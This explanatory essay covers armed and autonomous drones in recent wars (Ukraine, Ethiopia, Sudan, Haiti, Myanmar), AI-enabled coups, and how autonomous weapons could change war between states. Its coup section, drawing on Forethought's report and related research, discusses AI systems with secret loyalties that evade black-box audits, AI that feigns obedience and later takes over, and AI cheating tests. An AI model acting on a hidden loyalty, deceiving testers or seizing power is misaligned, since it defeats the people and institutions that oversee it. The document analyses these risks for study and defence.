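Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The missing antennas alone prove little, since a drone flying to preset coordinates needs none either. Stronger evidence comes from a small Nvidia computer that investigators found on board. Its data were unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found images of the terrain along the route and code showing which kinds of object the drone was to attack.

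Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. The reporters do not seem to have seen the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and they learned about the code from officials of a country at war with Russia. Still, hardware and software that others could inspect are far better evidence than anything published about the Kargu-2.

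The claim of a "first" is narrower than many headlines suggested. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case in which a *Russian* drone with such a system had caused *civilian* deaths. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) keeps both qualifications in its text. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) omits "civilian" and describes the deaths as the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

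Neither version conflicts with the Libyan claim, which concerned a Turkish drone and fighters, or with a third account, from Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a test around the middle of 2024 in which Ukrainian drones in a so-called Terminator mode reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar. The test became public only in June 2026. The source was a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, who described drones set to destroy anything in a given area (Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026)).

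| | Libya, 2020 | Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the drone | Forces of the Tripoli government | Ukraine | Russia |
| Who was hit | Haftar's retreating fighters | Russian soldiers | Three civilians |
| What humans decided | Unclear | The area | The petrol station |
| Evidence of autonomy | UN panel, largely from unnamed sources; Turkey denies it | An industry insider's account | Wreckage and code, examined by Ukrainian investigators |

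Under the usual definition, the Zaporizhzhia drone was an autonomous weapon because it selected its final target after launch. But the choice was small, because people had already picked the petrol station and the software only had to find a tank there. The drone failed to get round a building on the way, and the three victims were not its target. Otherwise, armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to keep a drone on a target that a pilot has already selected.

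Even this modest degree of autonomy matters to a ruler who fears that soldiers will refuse orders, because the drone does not need a pilot. A government could program it to fly to a public square, and developers can train its software to recognise people as easily as they can train it to recognise propane tanks. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do. Somebody would still have to choose the square, load the software and launch the drone. Nobody is known to have used this kind of drone to keep a government in power.

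### Ethiopia: drones against an army on the road

In November 2020, war began between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a party from the northern region of Tigray. The party had dominated the country for almost three decades. In 2021 the Tigrayan forces marched south and came within 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa. They had long supply lines, few air defences and no drones of their own.

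The Ethiopian government deployed remotely piloted drones from the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Turkey and China. According to *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*, published by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an institution of the US Department of Defense, this cheap air power helped the army stop the Tigrayan advance and counter-attack. By 2022 the army had surrounded Tigray's capital, and the war ended with a negotiated ceasefire and the disarmament of the Tigrayan forces. In January 2022 a drone strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit killed more than 50 people.

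Of the cases here, this one comes closest to drones determining who governs a country. But it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the victory, because the government also recruited huge numbers of soldiers and had the Eritrean army on its side. Drones could destroy a column of lorries on an open road, but surrounding a city took infantry, so the prime minister had to persuade a great many people to enlist.

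### Sudan: when the ruler's other army has drones

Sudan shows what can happen to counterbalancing once the army and its rival force both have an air arm. Omar al-Bashir, who ruled for three decades, built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. The two forces removed him together in 2019 and carried out another coup in 2021. In April 2023 they went to war with each other.

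Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, began with a large advantage in the air and carried out more than 90 per cent of the war's recorded drone strikes up to early 2025. The Africa Center reports that precision strikes by Turkish TB2s and Iranian drones were crucial to the offensives that pushed the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces out of populated areas around Khartoum in late 2024 and 2025. The Rapid Support Forces have no air force, but they acquired Chinese combat drones, Serbian drones supplied by the United Arab Emirates, and small exploding drones. From September 2024 they sent swarms of drones against El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, and in October 2025 they captured the city after a long siege.

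Burhan himself narrowly survived a drone attack on 31 July 2024, when two drones struck a military base in eastern Sudan while he was attending a graduation ceremony for cadets. A video shows him promising to fight on. Even a completely loyal presidential guard offers little protection against an attacker who strikes from a distance.

In Sudan, drones helped the army recover Khartoum and helped its rival keep fighting, and outside powers supplied both sides. This is evidence against the idea that drones simply strengthen whoever holds the capital. The drone swarms used there may have been partly autonomous, but no public evidence establishes this, and "swarm" can simply mean many drones arriving at once.

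### Haiti: a prime minister hires a drone force

By mid-2025 gangs controlled around 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital. The prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, had set up a task force outside the normal oversight of the national police. It combines police officers with nearly 200 foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who previously led the private military firm Blackwater. Since 1 March 2025 the task force has attacked gangs with small exploding drones.

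These drones are not autonomous. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), a report from Port-au-Prince, describes a pilot wearing closed goggles that show the view from the drone until it explodes. Caribbeanet Roundup also describes live video and remote control. A person therefore decides on each attack and can usually see who is standing nearby.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations in Haiti up to 21 January 2026, including 43 adults and 17 children who were reportedly not gang members (Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026)). Those 60 people made up about 5 per cent of the dead. The true share could be well above that, because the count depends on who decides which of the dead belonged to a gang. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds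 of civilians. By August 2026 the UN had received no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into such deaths, according to UN News' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026).

Il Post also calculates that each drone killed almost nine people, compared with about one in Ukraine, and suggests that Haiti's crowded streets may explain the difference. But Human Rights Watch counted operations, and a single operation can involve several drones, so the average per drone may be much lower. Using explosives in crowded streets is clearly dangerous. In September 2025, drones aimed at a party that gang members were attending in the Simon Pelé district killed children playing in the street.

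IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that drone strikes in Haiti rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January. Harm to civilians may have fallen since. The UN recorded 69 people without gang ties among the victims of drone strikes in the first quarter of 2026, and nine killed or injured in the second, six of them children (BINUH's *Haiti* (2026)).

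In their first year, the drones mostly changed how the gangs behaved rather than returning the capital to the government. Gang leaders kept moving, dug shelters, fortified buildings and surrounded themselves with residents, and by March 2026 the task force had not killed or captured any major leader. Security operations, which included the drones, then pushed gang members towards the plain north-east of the capital, where battles between rival gangs killed 463 people in three months. Other gangs attacked towns that had been largely peaceful.

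By late November the gangs had left some central districts, including streets they had held for years. The drones probably contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the Salvadoran troops who had arrived at the end of October with explosive drones of their own. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a mountain checkpoint that controls a road into the capital. He doubted that there were enough soldiers and police to hold the districts they had recently retaken.

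Of the cases here, Haiti comes closest to the scheme in which a few well-paid operators do the work of thousands of police. The contractors have no relatives in the districts they bomb and, according to Il Post's source, spend most of their time in a closed hotel, so the prime minister does not have to worry that they will sympathise with a crowd.

Vectus Global's contractors came to Haiti on a one-year contract, and the company needed a licence from the US State Department to export its services, so either the company or Washington could end the drone campaign without anybody in Haiti refusing an order. The known targets are armed gangs, which have political ties and ambitions but are not a peaceful opposition. UN human rights officials say that even strikes on these gangs could amount to unlawful targeted killings. It is impossible to know whether the same contractors would attack the prime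 minister's political rivals for the same fee, but a Haitian government that wanted them to would need to persuade only a few.

### Myanmar: drones on the rebels' side

The best evidence that cheap drones spread power comes from Myanmar. After the army seized power in February 2021, opponents of the coup began fitting commercial and agricultural drones with homemade bombs. Pilots flew these drones by hand, mostly against soldiers in fixed positions. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies launched an offensive in northern Shan State, near the Chinese border, and bombed army posts from the air before attacking them on foot. The army lost many posts and towns, and in January 2024 some 2,000 soldiers and their generals surrendered in the town of Laukkai.

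Drones in rebel hands can make a ruler's soldiers less reliable, at least until the ruler finds a way to protect them. This reverses the usual worry about drones and defection. A soldier in a remote outpost who hears drones every night and knows that no relief is coming has a good reason to give up.

Myanmar's generals partly countered the rebels' drones by buying Chinese drones and jamming equipment in larger numbers than the rebels could afford, and in 2025 they retook several towns. China also pressured the ethnic armies and arranged the return of Lashio, the largest city they had captured. The army had begun conscripting young men in 2024, which suggests that it still needed soldiers. Drones helped first the rebels and then the army, but after almost six years the military government has neither fallen nor regained the whole country.

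### Crowds and leaders as targets

All these drones flew in wars or in something close to war, but police have also used drones against protesters. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi, and some of the farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down. India is a democracy, tear gas is rarely lethal, and large numbers of police also stood at the barricades. But it would not be difficult to adapt such drones to drop grenades.

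An attack in Myanmar in October 2025 came closer to what critics of autonomous weapons fear. The military used a crewed motorised paraglider to bomb an evening protest against its rule in the town of Chaung-U, killing more than 20 protesters. The army didn't need distance or automation, because it already had a crew willing to fly low over a crowd and bomb it. When a ruler has such crews, drones add safety and convenience rather than a new power.

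Drones have also made rulers easier to attack. In August 2018 drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. Hun Sen, who governed Cambodia for 38 years and later became president of its Senate, has alleged a plot to kill him with drones. His claim is weak evidence of a plot, because he has long jailed opponents and driven them into exile, and an alleged assassination attempt gives him a pretext to arrest more. But the claim does show that fear of drones can add to the insecurity that makes rulers want them.

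### Who can get armed drones?

The Africa Center reports that at least 31 African countries have acquired military drones over the past two decades, and that governments have signed at least 15 purchase agreements every year since 2020. Nigeria has made the most acquisitions, with 18, followed by Algeria with 15, Ethiopia with 12 and Morocco with 11. Each acquisition is an agreement covering several drones or more than a dozen, and the figures include unarmed surveillance models, so they measure demand for drones better than the ability to kill with them.

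Turkey is the largest supplier, with 32 agreements, 28 of them since 2021. It built its drone industry mostly for its own political and security reasons, and it sells affordable drones to governments that do not want to depend on the major technological powers. Companies in nine African countries also make military drones, but they supply only about 12 per cent of the continent's market, so most governments there still need a foreign seller.

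Armed drone use is more concentrated than ownership. There were 484 drone strikes in 13 African countries in 2024, causing 1,176 casualties. Of these strikes, 264 were in Sudan and 145 in the Sahel. In both places, weakened military governments used Turkish drones to hold or retake territory. Mali and Burkina Faso, both in the Sahel, are insecure regimes because their present rulers took power in coups.

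Drones have not made Mali's rulers secure. Islamist and separatist groups stepped up their attacks in 2026, and the army and its allies responded with operations that hurt civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026) describes a video of a destroyed health centre in the northern village of Talahandak after an apparent army drone strike on 29 July. The army seems to have controlled the drone, and there is no sign that the drone was autonomous.

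Armed groups have been catching up, and the Africa Center finds that groups outside any government's control have acquired and used military drones in nine African countries. For a long time they could not manage larger drones such as the TB2, which typically comes as a package of six aircraft with ground stations and other equipment, and whose crews need months of training. Small commercial drones removed much of that barrier. In February 2025, jihadists attacking the town of Djibo in Burkina Faso reportedly used them to drop bombs made from plastic bottles on army positions.

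### When do drones favour the state?

The size of the drone explains much of the difference. Large drones favour governments, which have the money, airfields and diplomatic standing to buy and operate them. Small drones help rebels more, since rebels can order parts online and launch from a field. Governments also have to defend fixed sites such as barracks, ministries, power stations and the presidential palace, while guerrillas can move from place to place.

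Much then depends on the opponent.

| Conflict | Government's outside help | What its opponents had | What happened to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Turkish drones, air defences and advisers | Drones, jets and foreign backers | Government kept Tripoli but did not gain the east |
| Ethiopia, 2020–2022 | Drones from four countries, Eritrean troops | No drones, few air defences | Government survived and disarmed its opponents |
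| Sudan, since 2023 | Turkish and Iranian drones | Drones from several foreign sources | Army regained Khartoum, rival captured El Fasher |
| Myanmar, since 2021 | Chinese drones and diplomatic pressure | Cheap drones, experienced ethnic armies | Army lost large areas, then regained some |
| Haiti, since 2025 | Foreign contractors, later Salvadoran troops | Rifles, but no significant use of drones | Gangs left some districts and spread to others |

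Governments with armed drones did best when their opponents moved in the open and had no drones or air defences, as with the Tigrayan army. They gained less against fighters who could hide among residents, because drones let a government kill people in a neighbourhood but not govern it. In Somalia, American and Turkish strikes helped the government retake territory from the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The group responded by spreading out and returning to hit-and-run attacks wherever there were too few soldiers to hold the ground. When foreign powers equipped both sides, as in Libya and Sudan, neither side was able to win a final victory with its drones.

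Foreign suppliers are the least dependable of these advantages. The United Arab Emirates supplied air defences to Haftar, who was attacking a recognised government, and drones to the Rapid Support Forces, who were fighting another. But its drones also flew for the government of Ethiopia. A ruler who relies on imported drones depends less on his own officers but more on a foreign government, which may later prefer his rival.

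More autonomy could help either rebels or governments. A drone that finds its own target has no radio link to jam, so Myanmar's army would lose one of the defences it used against the rebels. It also needs no skilled pilot, and rebels tend to have few. But a government can buy thousands of these drones, and it usually has better maps, more data for training the software, and factories or suppliers that can replace losses. If small autonomous drones remain cheap and hard to stop, destroying a government will probably become easier than running one.

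Peaceful protesters have none of the rebels' advantages. They gather in the open at a place and time that the government often knows in advance, they have no drones or jammers, and hiding would defeat the purpose of protesting. The evidence that cheap drones spread power comes almost entirely from groups that were already armed, so it gives little reason to think drones would help a crowd like the one in Leipzig in 1989, whose best protection was that officials did not want to order force against it.

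## Could one person or a small group seize a state with an automated military?

Nobody could seize a state with machines alone today, because armed drones still need people to launch, supply and usually fly them. In the April 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that this may change, and that a single person could one day carry out a coup even in an established democracy. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Their argument depends partly on forecasts about AI and partly on the fact that plotters in ordinary coups rarely need much of the army.

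### How a few battalions can take a country

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game rather than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election among officers, which the more popular side wins. In a coordination game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to the definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or face a firing squad, so he tries to guess which side his colleagues will back, while they try to guess the same about him.

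Suppose an officer prefers the present government. In invented numbers, siding with the government is worth 10 to him if it survives, siding with the plotters is worth 6 if they win, and backing the losers is worth minus 20. He should join the plotters if he thinks their chance of winning is above 54 per cent. Even if winning with them were worth nothing to him, the threshold would rise only to 60 per cent, so his own preference matters much less than his guess about which side everybody else will take.

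Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose in a coup. They also did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or make them fire on comrades, which helps explain why coups are rarely bloody, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Plotters usually try to capture broadcasting stations early because they need other officers to believe the coup has already succeeded. Coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers because generals have more influence over what the rest of the army believes.

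*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts Singh's example of the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance in Moscow, but Yeltsin's side persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled an attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

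Orbach, a historian, accepts most of this but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data start in 1950. In July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army supported them. Few believed it once they knew that Hitler was alive, because everyone assumed that the soldiers would follow nobody else. In Japan in 1936, a revolt by junior officers failed after the emperor ordered the army to put it down. Singh's theory can accommodate part of this criticism, since officers can also use a shared ideology to predict what the others are likely to do.

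The plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt took over a television station but still failed, partly because President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable", and that plotters must shut down the stations they are not using. Orbach doubts that anyone can do this in a modern country.

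A few stubborn people can also defeat a coup that seems to be winning. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the flow of information and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested them.

### What Forethought assumes

Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as strategy, hacking and weapons development, and that could control robots that fully replace human soldiers. The report notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. It estimates that by 2030 one AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Because each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

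Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make coups easier. One is *singular loyalty*, where an AI system puts the orders of one person or a small group above the law and other authorities. A president has to earn and keep the loyalty of human officials, but developers could train loyalty into an AI workforce. Another is *secret loyalty*, where an AI system has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or institution it is supposed to work for. They think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this.

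The third is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials had AI far better than anyone else's, they could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone who might stop them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overthrows any existing political or military authority. It cites Forethought's report, so it is not independent support.

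Established democracies are safe from military coups at present. According to Good Authority, 80 per cent of sub-Saharan African countries had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* cites Singh's statistics showing that an army that has carried out one coup is much more likely to attempt another. Inkstick Media's *When Putsch Comes to Shove* gives two of Singh's reasons why countries such as Mali and Chad were vulnerable in 2021 and 2022: a recent history of successful coups and low economic development, neither of which applies to rich democracies.

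Forethought's explanation is that soldiers in these countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In Singh's terms, the coordination game favours democracy, because an officer invited to join a plot assumes that nobody else will. But this protection depends on the soldiers' beliefs, so a government that replaced them with automated systems would lose it. Most leading AI companies are American, so the United States might face this problem before countries with a long history of coups do.

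### When the law and the president disagree

Forethought's most detailed coup scenario requires no conspiracy at the start. As tension with a rival power rises, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some situations carry out an illegal order that makes a coup possible.

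This would be an *executive coup*, in which a leader who already holds office unlawfully seizes extra powers. Leaders have done this without AI, usually by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists over many years, as happened in Venezuela. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Do Militaries Launch Coups?* points out that the army can be pivotal here too, because a leader's power grab may fail if the generals do not help.

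Forethought gives several reasons why careful armed forces might still make this mistake. A head of state often has a legitimate claim to command the army and may want obedient machines for everyday reasons, long before considering a coup. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators judge whether they are legal. A machine that sometimes refused a commander would depart from normal practice, and many officers would distrust it. In a war scare, a badly designed chain of command might seem less dangerous than having no robots.

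If an automated army were mistakenly built to put the president ahead of the law, the mistake would be hard to notice, because nearly all of a president's orders to the army are lawful. In almost every exercise, the system would behave exactly like one that put the law first. The two would differ only in a crisis. Suppose a president who has lost an election declares an emergency and orders the robots to close the legislature. His lawyers say the order is legal, and the legislature's lawyers disagree. The highest court will not rule for a week, but the robots have to act or refuse that afternoon.

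Human soldiers would be confused as well, but some would refuse. Robots running the same software would probably all make the same choice, which would depend on how engineers had trained them years earlier. Training them to put the law first would not solve this, because somebody has to interpret the law. Forethought warns that if the machines always deferred to a court, its judges could stage a coup. A president could also use a very capable AI adviser to look for the legal argument most likely to persuade the robots.

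Davidson develops this scenario in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. The president could argue that no drone has ever checked whether its orders were legal, and that the new machines should work the same way. Davidson thinks a robot army answering only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that its text forbids one. Once he had such an army, the president might hardly need to use force. He could ignore the courts and the legislature a little more each month, and send the robots to clear the streets when people protested.

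Everything in this scenario happens in public until quite late, so legislators and judges have a chance to object before the robots enter service. But the president needs only enough political power to win one dispute over command of the robots, not secret technology or brilliant strategic advice. That makes this scenario more credible than those that depend on deceiving a whole military.

### Hidden loyalty, hacking and private armies

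Forethought describes three other routes. Military AI could be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, who could then turn it against the government. Someone much better at hacking than the army's defenders could take over some of the army's machines and disable others. Or a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could secretly build its own force.

Only the last of these routes could happen before a state had automated its army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that even a group outside the government might build such a force. This route is the most speculative, because it requires AI to design and manufacture weapons with few or no human workers, since workers might alert the authorities.

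### If only part of the army is automated

Davidson thinks a plotter might need the loyalty of only 10 per cent of the military's AI systems, provided the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Singh's theory explains why such a small share could be enough.

Suppose an army has ten equal units, three made up of robots and seven led by human commanders. The most easily swayed commander joins a coup once he sees three units taking part, the next once he sees four, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. Controlling one or two robot units would not be enough for a plotter to persuade anyone, but controlling all three would persuade the first commander, whose decision would persuade the second, and so on until the whole army joined. This could happen even if none of the commanders liked the plotter. In practice many would stand aside rather than join, which would serve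 him almost as well.

With an ordinary army, the plotter would have to recruit the commanders of those first three units, and any of them might report him. He would not have to recruit robots under his control, or doubt that they would attack. The Soviet plotters in 1991 had enough troops but stopped because they did not trust them to attack.

Robots could also make a coup harder. A false announcement that the government has fallen may persuade an officer to change sides, but it would have no effect on a robot unit that accepts only properly authorised orders. Such units could help defeat a coup, as loyal officers did in Ghana in 1967. Setting robots to stop, as a precaution, whenever the legal position was unclear would help any plotter who had other forces, because the robots would not block those forces.

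The human units might also resist more fiercely than Singh's evidence suggests, since few officers would have qualms about destroying a robot. But a commander who attacked the robots would still risk his own soldiers, while the plotter would risk only equipment. No coup has ever involved autonomous units, so it is hard to predict which consideration would matter more.

After taking the capital, a plotter would still have to keep power. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. A plotter with a partly automated army and an ordinary economy would face the same problem.

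### Slow armies and rival systems

Armed forces buy equipment slowly, test it heavily and already worry about foreign spies, and Davidson takes these obstacles seriously. He expects an automated military to use hundreds of different AI systems to control different equipment, and he thinks it might be very hard for a company to keep secret control over all of them. Human reviewers or less advanced AI might notice a flaw in the designs.

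Forethought replies that competition with other countries could push armies to automate hastily, especially if AI made military technology advance much faster. It adds that automating part of an army might be enough to seize power. Testing weapons when they are bought might also be too late if someone had corrupted the AI systems that helped design them.

Testing is a much better defence against hidden loyalty and hacking than against a flawed chain of command. The developer writes a *model specification* describing how a system should behave and uses it in training. Testers then check whether the system follows it. If the specification required the robots to obey the president, the testers would confirm that they did and approve them.

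Another objection is that many people will have powerful AI and can use it to stop a plotter. Davidson agrees that competition helps, and thinks even two independent companies would provide much of the benefit, since each could inspect the other's systems and one company's AI could shut down a robot controlled by the other's. But a government might buy everything from whichever company was furthest ahead. Separate suppliers also give less protection against a president who lawfully commands all their machines, and his opponents could not install their own AI on the government's robots. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that leaders who want more power may remove safeguards that get in their way.

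### Would the plotter stay in charge?

A plotter who relies on AI might lose power to it. An AI system that seemed obedient could have goals of its own and help with the coup only until it no longer needed a human leader. Forethought accepts that, for this reason, some coups might succeed only temporarily.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, hoped that the risk of an AI with hidden loyalties would deter plotters. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life to lose, and an executive who could give an AI a secret loyalty to himself should worry that it was hiding another loyalty from him. Even if he were 95 per cent sure of the AI, he would be taking a one-in-twenty chance of handing the country to a machine. Davidson was not convinced. He replied that the company might have tests that the AI had not learned to cheat, and that executives willing to sell a system to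 the army would already have decided to trust it. He conceded that a company worried about losing control of its AI would be slower to put it into the military, which would make a coup harder.

Filan's argument is strongest for people with a lot to lose and much weaker for an insecure ruler. A president who expects to be in prison next year may prefer a one-in-twenty risk from his robots, just as rulers have long accepted dangerous bodyguards because they feared their other enemies more.

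The plotter's downfall would not necessarily help anyone else either. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) point out in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that a faction can keep full control of a group of AI systems while the lawful authorities have lost it. Citizens could therefore lose their government to a plotter whether his machines kept obeying him or later replaced him.

After such a coup, it might be hard to tell whether a person or the AI systems had taken power. In the online discussion of Forethought's report, one participant suggested that a successful coup would be evidence that AI was under human control, since the machines could have kept the country for themselves but gave it to a person. A more sceptical reply to the report was that AI systems might keep a human leader in place for a while simply to make dealing with other governments easier. The sceptical view is more convincing, because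 a machine that planned to take over later would behave the same way at first.

### What changed in 2026

AI progress in 2026 has brought exclusive access closer than any other part of Forethought's scenario. Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for public release. It limited access to its own staff and selected outside organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which used the model to strengthen their defences. Forethought had recommended giving defenders this kind of early access, but the arrangement also meant one private company decided who could use the model and who could prepare for others like it.

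*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and warned that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing. By late 2026 the leading companies had stronger models than those they had released, and AI was writing most of their code and doing a growing share of their research. If this continues, fewer employees will understand each new system well enough to notice that someone has tampered with it.

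In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) experimentally produced secret loyalty in small research models. Tests from the outside mostly missed it, but checks of the training data caught it. This gives armies a reason to insist on seeing the data, though it does not show that anyone could hide such a loyalty in a large military system.

Other conditions that the scenario assumes are further from being met. Forethought expected the number of leading AI developers to shrink, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI led in April 2025 and still do, and the best freely downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind. Machines that can replace soldiers are much further away. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia only had to find a target at a petrol station, while a coup would need machines that could hold government buildings for days among crowds and hostile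 troops. The flawed chain of command is therefore not yet an immediate danger, although governments could decide whom such machines should obey long before buying them.

### How likely is it?

Forethought's report calls the risk "alarmingly high" but does not give a number. When asked on AXRP about the United States, Davidson put the risk at about 10 per cent but called the figure "very made up". This was roughly the same as his estimate for AI itself taking over. He did not give a date by which it might happen.

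Davidson's estimate is rough. He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that anyone would take an egregious step, or that the plan would then work, and suggested a chance of perhaps 40 per cent for each. Multiplying these gives 16 per cent. Using 25 per cent for each would give about 6 per cent, and using 60 per cent would give 36 per cent. Davidson also wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or a president might attempt a coup.

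He considers China and Russia much more exposed to an executive coup, since their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power, but gave no figure for them. In such countries, AI might make an existing autocracy permanent rather than start a coup.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a future in which nobody needs a coup. Americans continue to vote and grow richer, while a handful of people with the best AI decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Qureshi, who conducted the interview, reports Hadshar's concern that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed may not work against vast numbers of fast AI workers. An estimate of the chance of a coup would exclude this outcome, because no one would have taken power illegally and there might be no single day when soldiers or anyone else had an order to refuse.

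## Could one state use autonomous forces to dominate others?

A government that can fight without risking many soldiers takes less political risk when it threatens or attacks a weaker country. Remotely piloted drones have already made small uses of force more common, and autonomous weapons would probably continue this trend. They would help much less against a country that can hit back hard. The forecast that one state could come to dominate all the others depends on AI speeding up economic growth far beyond any historical rate.

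### When machines die instead of soldiers

Leaders usually lose support at home when their soldiers die. Voters may turn against the war, and in a dictatorship the soldiers' families or their officers may turn against the ruler. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons reduce this domestic opposition and so make wars of aggression easier to start. They think the problem gets worse as the weapons improve. Even if each war killed fewer civilians, more frequent wars could outweigh the gain.

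In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) model a government as willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is greater than zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it wants and *c* is the cost of the war.

In a hypothetical example, a government has a 60 per cent chance of winning territory it values at 100, so its expected gain from attacking is 60. It would lose 30 in money and equipment and 50 in political damage from casualties. These losses total 80, more than the expected gain, so it does not attack. If machines replace most of its soldiers and reduce the political damage to 10, the losses fall to 40 and the government has reason to attack.

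The defender makes a similar calculation. Suppose it values the territory at 120, because its own people live there, and faces the same costs as the attacker. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, it can expect to keep 48 by fighting, before costs.

| | Attacker's expected gain and cost | Defender's expected gain and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither automates | 60 against 80 | 48 against 80 | Neither is willing to fight |
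| Only the attacker automates | 60 against 40 | 48 against 80 | The defender gives in |
| Both automate, same odds | 60 against 40 | 48 against 40 | Both would rather fight than give in |
| Both automate, attacker's chance falls to 35 per cent | 35 against 40 | 78 against 40 | The attacker stays at home |

If only the attacker automates, it may get the territory without fighting. If both sides automate and the odds stay the same, a war that neither would have fought before becomes possible. They would still do better to make a deal, since they would lose a combined 80 by fighting, but they have less reason to compromise than when they would have lost 160. The defender's machines keep the peace only if they make an attack less likely to succeed or increase the attacker's losses.

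A defender that cannot afford such machines can try to inflict other losses on the attacker. In the example, missiles that could do another 30 of damage to the attacker's cities would make even a fully automated attack unprofitable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect some weak countries to turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because they could no longer deter an invader by killing its soldiers.

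The argument applies only to leaders who suffer politically when soldiers die. Russia's government has fought in Ukraine for years despite very heavy casualties, so automation would remove less of a restraint there than in a country where a few hundred deaths could decide an election. In this respect, autonomous weapons might change the behaviour of democracies more than that of secure dictatorships.

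### More force, less escalation

The use of remotely piloted drones supports part of the argument. Sterbenz and Trager report that the United States lost 10 per cent of its aircrew in Vietnam, but no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. They suggest that the United States may have become involved in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen partly because drones put so few American lives at risk, and not only because of the aims of the war on terror.

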